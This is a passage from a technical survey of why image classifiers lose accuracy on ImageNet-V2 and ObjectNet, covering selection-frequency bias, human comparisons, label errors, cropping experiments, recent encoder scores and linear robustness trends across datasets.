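Take ten annotators and α = β = 2. The raw pool then has a mean of 2/4 = 0.5 and the target a mean of 3/5 = 0.6. The replica is 10/14 target and 4/14 raw pool, so its mean is

(10/14) · 0.6 + (4/14) · 0.5 = 0.571.

Acceptance is proportional to 10s + 2, so a photograph that nobody ought to select (s = 0) is still accepted at one sixth the rate of a perfect one (s = 1). With 40 annotators the mean would rise to 0.591, but it would stay below 0.6 with any finite number. The replicators could not see the problem in their data, because the votes they used for matching would average 0.6 in both sets.

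Fresh votes can reveal this bias, so Engstrom and colleagues showed old and new photographs together, each to 40 new annotators. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. The earlier figures were 71% and 73%, so the new set had gone from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both figures rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues admitted only workers with a good record. That change could affect the comparison, but they also found signs of the bias in the original votes. When they used five of each photograph's votes for matching and the rest for measurement, the selection frequency calculated from the matching votes was two to three points too high. Cutting the number of annotators from ten to five also widened the accuracy gap from about 12 to 14 points, which is consistent with the toy model.

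They then estimated how much accuracy classifiers would have lost if the true frequencies had matched. The simplest method groups the ImageNet-V2 photographs by their share of the 40 votes, measures accuracy in each group, and weights the groups to match the mix in the old test set. This reduces the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remains because 40 votes give only a noisy estimate of the true frequency. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates this bias by repeating the calculation with one annotator left out each time, reduces the drop to 4.6 points. Fitting smooth curves to the true frequencies gives a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

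The 3.6 estimate is the lowest of the three and depends most on modelling choices, although Engstrom and colleagues found that it changed little when they varied those choices. They think the true remainder could be even smaller, because their method ignores differences between strict and lenient annotators. They also mention that the old photographs have a separate advantage, because they had to satisfy annotators in both the original project and the new experiment.

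The correction also reduces the slope of the line to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. So it is no longer clear that better models lose less accuracy, which weakens one argument against overuse of the test set as the cause of the drop. Still, a slope near 1 shows no sign of the diminishing returns that heavy overuse should produce.

### Trained people on the same photographs

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested whether people also do worse on ImageNet-V2. The team included all four researchers who built it. To make the comparison fair, three of them first reviewed 182,597 different predictions that 72 models made on about 40,000 photographs from both sets. They marked each prediction as right or wrong, so a photograph could have more than one correct answer. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting score multi-label accuracy.

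Five of the authors then trained for the task. They studied photographs from the 30,000 that they would not use in the test and wrote a guide to easily confused classes. In the test, each person labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new photographs in random order, without knowing which was which. They could consult the guide and 100 training photographs per class. They had no time limit and typically took 26 seconds per photograph.

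The table shows multi-label accuracy for the five people and three networks. AdvProp and FixRes were among the best networks of the time, and FixRes had also trained on a billion Instagram pictures.

| | Original | ImageNet-V2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | −5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
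| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | −0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.7 |

Accepting several labels as correct reduces the networks' drop in accuracy but does not eliminate it. All 72 models lost between 5 and 8 points, while no person lost as much as one point. The gap was wider on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, which don't require distinguishing dog breeds. On these classes, person C scored 99.1% on the old photographs and 99.8% on the new ones, while FixRes fell from 95.0% to 89.1%.

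Person A was less accurate than AdvProp and FixRes on the old photographs but more accurate than both on the new ones. So the result is not explained by people making few mistakes and therefore having little accuracy to lose.

One weakness of the experiment is that three of the five people had reviewed the test photographs earlier. They then stayed away from them for six months, though, and persons D and E, who had not seen them, did just as well. With 1,000 photographs per set, the standard error of each person's change is about one point, so people's accuracy might really drop by a point or two. Shankar and colleagues also don't say which of the three new test sets the photographs came from. A mixture of all three would have lowered top-1 accuracy by only about four points on average, so ResNet-50's loss of 8.4 points suggests they used the matched set.

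### Whether the two findings conflict

The two findings seem to conflict at first. If biased matching explains 8.1 points of the 11.7-point drop, the drop looks like the result of a flaw in the experiment. But people scored about the same on both test sets, which suggests that the flaw is in the classifiers.

But the two papers address different questions. Engstrom and colleagues explain how ImageNet-V2 came to contain photographs that crowd workers select less often, and do not dispute that classifiers do worse on them. Shankar and colleagues compare people and networks on the ImageNet-V2 photographs, regardless of why these differ from the photographs in the original test set. Together, the results suggest that photographs with a lower selection frequency are harder for classifiers but barely harder for trained people with time to think.

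Untrained people may be more like the classifiers, since the crowd workers selected the new photographs 4.5 points less often. Shankar and colleagues leave open whether people with less training would keep their accuracy on the new photographs. The new photographs may also have taken the trained labellers longer. The median time was at most a minute for 756 of the old photographs and 714 of the new ones, a difference of about two standard errors. Comparing trained people with classifiers at equal selection frequency would show whether the remaining 3.6 points are specific to machines, but neither paper does this.

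The bias explains most of the apparent gap in accuracy between the two test sets, so it matters a great deal to anyone asking whether ten years of ImageNet scores were inflated. It matters less to a safety engineer, because nobody screens the images a machine receives in service to match a test set's selection frequencies. A robot may well meet more ambiguous views than either test set contains, and the engineer needs to know the classifier's accuracy on those views. The useful finding for the engineer is that accuracy can fall by several points on correctly labelled photographs that a trained person still recognises.

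### Wrong and incomplete labels

The drop may also come from the labels. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models and found that top-1 accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 14 points on ImageNet-V2. When they accepted any valid label, the range became 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. They conclude that the drop is largely due to single-label scoring.

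That conclusion goes too far, because the extra labels came from two separate projects. Under these labels, 48% of ImageNet-V2 photographs have more than one correct answer, compared with 16% of the old ones. Part of that difference probably reflects how readily each project accepted extra labels, and more generous labeling of the new set would hide a real loss of accuracy. Anzaku and colleagues cite much closer figures from Shankar's team, 34.4% and 30.0%, based on 1,000 photographs from each set. That team's results are better evidence because it applied one procedure to both sets, and it still found losses of 5 to 8 points.

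Many labels are wrong, far more than the competition organisers' own check suggested. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimate that at least 6% of the validation labels are wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 validation photographs with trained annotators and help from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, a third of the photographs have several valid labels, and 3.8% of the photographs show none of the 1,000 classes.

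Volkov and colleagues also estimate that at least 436 of the 10,000 labels in ImageNet-V2 are wrong. They looked at photographs where GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, a model trained on captioned pictures, gave the same answer. On the old set, 4.7% of these shared answers were wrong according to the corrected labels. On ImageNet-V2, 11.2% of 6,801 shared answers disagreed with the label. They attribute the excess (6.4% of 6,801, or about 436) to label errors.

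This calculation assumes that the models are as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on the old photographs, which is the point in dispute. Some of the 436 may therefore be the models' mistakes. Others may be correct answers that name a second object, since ImageNet-V2 has one label per photograph while the corrected labels allow several. Label errors can explain a drop only if they are more common in the new set. Recht and colleagues checked every new photograph by hand, and Volkov and colleagues expect the two sets to have similar problems.

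### Scores of newer models

Volkov and colleagues scored several recent models against both the original and the corrected labels, excluding photographs that show none of the classes. GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 are vision-language models. EVA-02 is a vision transformer, which Volkov and colleagues group with the models trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels |
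|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| SigLIP2 (largest version) | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

These scores are for the old photographs, so they don't show how much accuracy the models would lose on ImageNet-V2. They do give some evidence of what models learn from ImageNet, because EVA-02 repeats many of its labeling mistakes. Of the 48,114 photographs scored, 4,150 have a wrong original label. EVA-02 gave a valid answer for about 97% of the other 43,964, so it can have matched the original label on at most 42,570 of them. It matched the original label on about 43,940 photographs overall, so at least 1,370 of those matches must be with wrong labels, or about a third of the 4,150. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 gives no such minimum.

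EVA-02 could hardly do this by chance with 1,000 classes to choose from. The likely reason is that the training labels contain the same systematic mistakes, such as one species of snake labelled as another. *Are we done with ImageNet?* had already raised the question of whether researchers were overfitting to the quirks of the labelling procedure, and reported that recent gains were substantially smaller on newly collected labels. ImageNet-V2 is poorly suited to detecting such overfitting. It copies the original procedure, so a model that has learned the procedure's quirks may benefit from them on both sets.

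Label errors are an even bigger problem in test sets built from pictures that models get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36% to 44% of the pictures in one such collection, ImageNet-Hard, have a wrong label. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the errors that top models still make on ImageNet and found that nearly half were not real errors, though another 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. An engineer who collects a classifier's failures in service would likewise have to separate real errors from apparent ones before counting them. ImageNet-V2 avoids this particular problem because Recht and colleagues fixed its contents before running any classifier on it.

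## ObjectNet: photographs with random pose, background and viewpoint

Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's collection procedure as closely as they could, but could not say which difference between the old and new photographs had lowered accuracy. In *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues deliberately made their photographs differ from ImageNet's in pose, background and viewpoint. They set each of these at random and recorded the settings for every photograph.

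The researchers who built ObjectNet worried that people put only certain kinds of photographs online. In these photographs, chairs stand upright and plates appear in kitchens, seen from above. A network can score well by learning these regularities, but it will then fail in a home where a chair has fallen over or a plate is on a bed.

### Random instructions for each photograph

Barbu and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to photograph objects in their homes. Each worker saw a list of ten objects and picked one they owned, or asked for ten more. A phone app then assigned a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), a camera position (above the object, at 45 degrees or to the side) and one of 50 orientations for the object.

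The app described most objects in one to four words and showed no sample picture, so that workers asked for a chair, for example, would not look for one particular kind. Orientations are hard to put into words, so the app drew a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the usual pose to the requested one, and the app then laid the box over the camera image as a guide. Workers matched the requested orientation to within about 20 degrees.

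In total, 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, of which the team kept 50,000. The most common fault, in 23% of cases, was a photograph of a screen instead of a real object. Checkers rejected only clear violations, so photographs that were merely hard to recognise stayed in. The final set has 313 classes with about 160 photographs each, and 113 of the classes also appear in ImageNet.

ObjectNet has no training set, and its licence forbids using the photographs to adjust any model's parameters. Each photograph has a red border one pixel wide, which lets anyone searching a training collection recognise copies of the test photographs. Testers must remove the border before testing a model.

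ObjectNet contains only indoor objects that a person can safely pick up and turn. Barbu and colleagues did not control lighting, clutter or occlusion, and they describe most objects as centred and hardly hidden. They planned a later version with partly hidden objects, which *Growing ObjectNet* (Mayo, Lu and colleagues, 2022) describes. In preliminary experiments, models adapted fairly easily to artificial occlusion but not to real occlusion. An engineer who tests the deviation "object partly hidden" by pasting patches onto pictures could therefore get too favourable a result.

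### Accuracy on the shared classes

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the ObjectNet photographs correctly. On ImageNet-V2, networks' accuracy dropped by about 11 to 14 points.

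Networks that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but six years of progress had not narrowed the gap between accuracy on the two. Allowing five guesses didn't narrow it either, so the drop is not simply a matter of networks ranking the right object second.

Barbu and colleagues compared ResNet-152's accuracy across the recorded settings to find the causes of the drop. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. They conclude that the three properties together account for much of the drop, and report that accuracy mostly returns to its usual level when they keep only the better settings.

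These figures are probably too high because of how they calculated them. They ranked the settings separately within each class, from most to least accurate, and then averaged over the classes. Ranking turns random variation into an apparent effect. Suppose the room made no difference and the network's true accuracy was 29% in all four. Each shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room, so the measured accuracy for one room has a standard error of

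√(0.29 · 0.71 / 41) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points. On average, the highest of four such measurements exceeds the lowest by about 2.06 standard errors, which is 15 points, the same as the reported gap. For the three viewpoints, the same calculation gives about 10 of the 15 points. The true chance gaps would be somewhat smaller, because accuracy varies widely between classes, from under 5% for plates to over 60% for safety pins. Rotation is harder to assess, and Barbu and colleagues warn that some rotations have few photographs per class.

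Ranking the settings on half the photographs and measuring accuracy on the other half would have avoided the problem. Keeping only the better settings has the same flaw if accuracy is measured on the same photographs used to choose the settings.

The drop is still 40 to 45 points, but these figures can't show how much of it is due to pose, background or viewpoint. The workers' photographs also differ from ImageNet's in ways that nobody randomised, such as the phones, the lighting and the tidiness of the rooms. A control group of photographs by the same workers, with each object in its usual place and pose, would have measured the combined effect of these other differences.

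An analyst using guidewords could list all three properties, since "orientation other than upright" and "background other than the usual room" are physical deviations. In this respect, ObjectNet suits guideword analysis much better than ImageNet-V2 does. But the analyst can't determine from either the list or the breakdown which deviations matter most.

### Retraining on ObjectNet photographs

Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their own licence by retraining the final layer of ResNet-152 on part of ObjectNet and testing it on the rest. They wanted to check whether the photographs had some peculiarity that a network could quickly learn.

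| Training photographs per class | Accuracy, 113 shared classes | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

ObjectNet's creators contrast the ten-point gain from eight photographs per class with an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, where the same number had raised accuracy by about 37 points. They infer that the random poses, backgrounds and viewpoints make ObjectNet difficult. The comparison is loose, though, because the survey's baseline was apparently a classifier that had seen one picture per class, whereas ResNet-152 had already trained on over a thousand ImageNet photographs of each shared class and had less left to learn.

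Retraining the final layer also leaves the network's features unchanged. The low ceiling of 50% is therefore good evidence that features learned from ImageNet don't separate these objects well in unusual poses, but not that a network trained on such photographs from the start would have the same trouble.

### Running classifiers on the object alone

Ali Borji raised the main challenge to the reported size of the drop, first in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and then more fully in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021). He argues that Barbu and colleagues confused two tasks. Object recognition means naming a single object, usually seen close up, while object detection means finding objects in a scene that contains several. The networks had learned recognition, but many ObjectNet photographs show a whole corner of a room.

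Borji drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and ran six networks on the contents of the boxes. Accuracy was about 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results for the same networks, and 20 to 30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on the full photographs. Borji's scores for the full photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because Barbu and colleagues had averaged predictions over altered copies of each photograph.

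The smaller figure is the safer estimate of how much of the published drop the boxes recover, and it leaves a gap of 25 to 35 points. Even if the boxes added 30 points to the published scores, which Borji considers the best case, the gap would still be about 15 points. Borji therefore agrees with Barbu and colleagues that networks do much worse on ObjectNet.

Bananas benefited greatly from the boxes. Accuracy on them was 27% with the full photographs and 70% with the boxes. Cropping to a box changes three things at once, however:

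- It removes other objects that could distract the network.
- It makes the banana larger in the network's input, closer to its usual size in ImageNet.
- It removes other correct answers, which the single label per photograph would count as wrong.

Borji ran a further experiment that helps to separate the effects of clutter and object size. Using ten classes from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlined objects, Borji trained one ResNet-18 on full pictures, one on boxes cropped around the objects, and one on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. Their accuracies were 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%. Most of the gain came from cropping to the box, which removed some clutter and also enlarged the object. Over 40% of the pixels in the boxes did not belong to the object, but removing them added only 2.3 points, which could be chance with 300 test pictures. Object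 size may therefore matter at least as much as clutter, which would fit the higher flip rates that Azulay and Weiss measured for small objects. The network trained on cut-out objects was also the steadiest when Borji shifted, resized or rotated the pictures.

Barbu and colleagues describe many of the backgrounds as "not particularly cluttered", while Borji considers ObjectNet more cluttered than ImageNet but admits in the first paper to not having measured this. While drawing the boxes, Borji also found wrong labels, objects in dim light, objects largely covered by the hand holding them, and a pet food container identifiable only by its label. Such photographs may account for some of the remaining gap. Barbu and colleagues did not include dim light or occlusion among the settings they recorded, though an analyst would have listed both.

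### How quickly people recognise the objects

In a pilot test by Barbu and colleagues, seven people named the objects in ObjectNet photographs with about 95% accuracy. They were allowed to name everything in the scene, which is easier than guessing the one object the label refers to. The photographs they consistently got wrong showed unusual examples of a class or viewpoints that hid the object's shape.

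Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, ran a much larger test, which included ImageNet photographs for comparison. They took 2,500 photographs from each collection, in 50 shared classes, and cropped each to a square around the object. Each photograph appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image followed immediately to interrupt further visual processing, and the viewer then chose one of 50 class names with no time limit. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration, which gave 200,382 answers for the 4,771 photographs the team analysed.

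The minimum viewing time of a photograph is the shortest duration at which at least half of the viewers name the object correctly. The spread of difficulty was very similar in the two collections, and people's accuracy did not differ between them. People made many errors at the shortest durations, so the task was hard enough that a difference in difficulty could have shown up.

In a laboratory version with 12 people and 200 photographs, accuracy after 10 seconds was close to 100%. It was about ten points lower among the online workers, probably because they were more distracted.

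Most networks lost a lot of accuracy on photographs that people needed longer to recognise, and the accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet widened on those photographs. In most families of models, larger versions improved mainly on the easy photographs. The exception was CLIP, a family of models trained on pictures and their captions, whose larger versions improved on hard photographs too.

The cropping removed the clutter and small objects that Borji identified as part of the problem, so the experiment compares people and networks on pose, viewpoint and unusual examples. People might also need longer, or make more mistakes, if they first had to find the object in the full photograph.

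Mayo and colleagues also investigated what makes a photograph hard for people. The hardest ones often had poor lighting, occlusion or some blur. Yet they found no correlation between viewing time and an existing set of annotations that rates ImageNet photographs on 16 properties, including pose and lighting. They describe hard photographs as atypical "in innumerable different ways". A guideword list built from such properties might therefore miss many of the photographs that are hard for people, and these tend to be even harder for networks.

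### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Recent image encoders have closed most of the original gap. An encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. *DINOv3* (2025) compares many encoders by keeping each one fixed and using ImageNet to train a simple classifier on its output. This is close to the original test, because the classifier learns its labels from ImageNet alone. DINOv2, DINOv3 and Franca learned from unlabelled pictures, while SigLIP 2 and PEcore learned from captioned ones.

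| Encoder | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | 84.8% | 54.5% | 30.3 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 |

The best encoders lose 9 to 10 points on ObjectNet, compared with 40 to 45 for the networks of 2012 to 2018, so the gap has shrunk by about three quarters. The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 classes, but this makes little difference because Barbu and colleagues found the classes shared with ObjectNet only slightly harder than average. DINOv3 loses 7.0 points on ImageNet-V2, a careful replication of ImageNet's test set, and only slightly more on ObjectNet's random poses and backgrounds.

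A high ImageNet score is still no guarantee. Franca is only 2.5 points behind DINOv2 on ImageNet but 12 points behind on ObjectNet.

Models trained on captions can also classify pictures without labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The model encodes each class name and picks the one whose encoding best matches the picture's. *Perception Encoder* (2025), the paper that introduced PEcore, reports zero-shot scores for both the shared classes and the full set.

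| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 shared classes | ObjectNet, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEcore, largest | 85.4% | 88.2% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | 85.0% | 88.0% | 78.1% |
| InternVL-C | 83.2% | 80.6% | 67.2% |
| PEcore, smallest | 78.4% | 71.9% | 58.3% |

On the shared classes, the two strongest models score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, so the gap has closed by this measure. But the measure is generous, because choosing among 113 household objects is easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy falls by about nine points when the list grows to 313 names, and some of the 200 additional classes, such as the several kinds of towel and shoe, may also be easy to confuse. *Perception Encoder* argues that reporting only the shared classes rewards models for doing well on ImageNet's classes, and recommends the full set as a test of generality.

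Zero-shot scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for a single model. For the smallest version of OpenAI's original CLIP with 32-pixel patches, *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports 54.7% on ObjectNet, while Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) report 44.1%. Their ImageNet scores are within about a point of each other. Differences in the class names, the wording around them or the cropping could explain the ten-point difference on ObjectNet, which is as large as the whole remaining gap for the best encoders.

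The 2026 paper also reports training this CLIP model further on a collection of captioned web pictures, using three different methods. All three raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 to 2.2 points and lowered it on ObjectNet by 3.1 to 3.7 points. An engineer who checked only the ImageNet score would have recorded an improvement.

The gap remains for small models, which matter for machines with limited computing power. The smallest PEcore scores 6.5 points lower on ObjectNet's shared classes than on ImageNet, even though the list of classes to choose from is easier on ObjectNet.

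### Overlap with training pictures

PEcore was trained on 5.4 billion pictures from the web and SigLIP 2 on 10 billion. ObjectNet has been public since 2019, so these collections could contain its photographs or very similar ones.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this explanation on a smaller scale. They began with about 200 million captioned web pictures plus ImageNet's training photographs. For each ObjectNet photograph, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph, then deleted every web picture that was more similar to the ObjectNet photograph than that one. This left a collection no closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet is. They measured similarity with an existing CLIP model, which gives nearby numbers to pictures that share content and style.

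The procedure removed only 266,025 pictures, and a CLIP model trained on the rest scored 43.7% on ObjectNet, compared with 44.0% before. Deleting pictures that resembled other test sets instead gave ObjectNet scores between 44.1% and 45.3%, so a change of 0.3 points is well within the variation between training runs. The method can detect a real effect, since deleting pictures similar to a test set of sketches lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%.

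This is good evidence that near-copies did not produce that model's ObjectNet score, but weaker evidence about the encoders of 2025, which score almost twice as high and trained on later collections 25 to 50 times as large. The experiment also kept web pictures that were no closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet's are, and some of these may show household objects at odd angles. A model that learned from them would have gained a real ability rather than memorised the test.

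Test photographs can influence a model even when they do not overlap with its training data. The licence forbids training on ObjectNet, but developers still look at its scores when they choose between designs. *Perception Encoder* includes ObjectNet accuracy in its comparison of different versions of the training data. As with ImageNet, such choices could inflate the scores, though probably only slightly.

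A new set of photographs would test both possibilities, because no existing model could have trained on it and no developer could have used it to choose a design. Barbu and colleagues automated the collection of photographs partly so that they could replace ObjectNet regularly.

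## Comparing many models across datasets

A single classifier's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet could be peculiar to that classifier. To check, researchers test hundreds of classifiers on the same two test sets and plot accuracy on the new set against accuracy on the old one. For many pairs of test sets, the points lie close to a line, so researchers can roughly predict a new classifier's drop from its accuracy on the old set. Recht and colleagues found such a line for ImageNet-V2 and proposed a statistical model that would produce it.

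### The Gaussian difficulty model

Recht and colleagues assume that each image has a difficulty τ and each classifier j has a skill s_j, both single numbers. In their model, the classifier gets the image right with probability Φ(s_j − τ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This probability is one half when skill equals difficulty. They also assume that the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ².

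The classifier's accuracy is the average of Φ(s_j − τ) over the images. To calculate it, let Z be a standard normal variable independent of τ. Then Φ(s_j − τ) is the probability that Z ≤ s_j − τ, so the accuracy is the probability that Z + τ ≤ s_j. The sum Z + τ is also normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, which gives

accuracy = Φ((s_j − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹, called the probit, removes the outer Φ. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probits of a classifier's accuracy on two test sets. Solving the first equation for s_j and substituting the result into the second gives

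a₂ = u · a₁ + v, where u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

The skill has dropped out, so every classifier lies on the same line.

Suppose both variances are 1 and the new images are harder by 0.5 on average. Then u = 1 and v = −0.5/√2 = −0.354. An accuracy of 80% has a probit of 0.842, which falls to 0.488, an accuracy of 69%. An accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.282, which falls to 0.928, an accuracy of 82%. The better classifier loses 8 points and the other loses 11, although the images became harder by the same amount for both. A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is more robust to the change.

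These round numbers happen to fit ImageNet-V2 well. The table applies the same offset of −0.354 to the original ImageNet scores of five classifiers.

| Classifier | Original accuracy | Predicted new accuracy | Measured new accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.6% | 61.9% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 23.1% | 24.1% |

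One number predicts all five scores to within 1.5 points, including the score for Fisher vectors, which the straight line through plain percentages predicted to be 19%. But we can't tell from this number what makes an image difficult, because any mixture of properties that made images harder for all classifiers alike would produce the same line. Recht and colleagues warn against taking the model as the true explanation.

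### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use such a line as a baseline. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard accuracy of x. The effective robustness of a model f is

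ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

In the example above, β(80%) is 69%, so a model that scored 80% on the original test set and 73% on the shifted one would have an effective robustness of 4 percentage points. A training technique can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies, so Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that the technique causes.

They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including new photographs, artificial corruptions such as noise and fog, and adversarial attacks. They fitted the baseline to 78 models trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way. The line accounted for nearly all of the variation between these models on ImageNet-V2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

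Most techniques meant to make models robust left them on or near the line for new photographs. Training on larger and more varied collections was the only approach that helped on several datasets, and the gains were small. EfficientNet-L2, trained with 300 million extra pictures, lost 7.5 points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the line. But a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures was slightly below the line. The amount of data alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged.

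Engineers often test classifiers on artificially corrupted pictures because these are easy to make. Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. These figures are less informative because hardly any model had much effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, which left little variation to predict.

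Results also depend on the shift. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, one model trained on heavily altered pictures was 11.2 points above the line. Still, noise, blur and fog are typical entries in a guideword list, and good performance on them does not reliably predict performance on ordinary new photographs.

The plot for ImageNet-A has a different shape. The dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, but for more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. An engineer who tests a replacement model on the old model's failures should expect the results to exaggerate the improvement in a similar way.

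### Where the line holds and where it breaks

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for linear trends on many more datasets, using over 3,000 models ranging from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers. The table shows R², the share of the variation in probit accuracy that a linear fit accounts for.

| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
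| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite pictures, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras in new places | 0.88 or 0.54 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

On CIFAR-10.2, changing a model's settings, stopping its training early or giving it 1% of the training data moved it along the same line. On the wildlife camera pictures, networks pre-trained on ImageNet followed one line (0.88) and networks trained from scratch followed another, looser one (0.54). On the satellite pictures, both groups followed the same line. Miller and colleagues suggest that pre-training on ImageNet helps networks handle varied viewpoints, which is useful for a new wildlife camera but not for satellite pictures, which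 are all taken from above.

The worst case was Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Slides from different hospitals differ mainly in staining and imaging. An analyst could list both as physical deviations but could not tell from standard accuracy how much harm they do. ImageNet-V2 is the opposite case, since nobody can name the deviation but its effect is predictable to within a point or two.

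Miller and colleagues offer a theory for why lines appear. Take two classes whose examples scatter around the points μ and −μ in a space of d dimensions, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier whose weights form a vector θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift change μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and change σ to γσ. The probit of the new accuracy is

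(α/γ) · (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ).

The first term is the old probit times a constant, which gives a line. The second term is the deviation from that line. When d is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is only about 1/√d.

The proof assumes that Δ does not depend on the classifiers, which fails if an adversary picks the shift to fool them. It also assumes that the spread grows by the same factor in every direction. Gaussian noise breaks this second condition in real pictures because it adds the same variance in every direction, so it matters most in directions where pictures naturally vary little. Two equally accurate classifiers may depend on those directions to different degrees. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise that varied across directions in the same proportions as the CIFAR-10 pictures do, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

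### Cases where the trend reverses

On some data, models with higher standard accuracy do worse after the shift. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten trained networks and retrained each one's final layer many times on Camelyon17, for between one and ten passes over the data. They also trained groups of 24 final layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. Within nearly every network, some versions were more accurate on the new hospital but less accurate on the familiar ones. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only the versions trained for ten passes, with all the networks together.

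Teney and colleagues conclude that earlier studies missed such trade-offs because they tested too narrow a selection of models. Inverse patterns also appeared, to different extents, in four of five further datasets. The researchers suggest the cause is a feature that helps on one dataset and misleads on the other, such as a background that appears with one class in training and another in deployment. They expect such features to become more common as shifts grow larger, and they consider ImageNet-V2 a mild shift.

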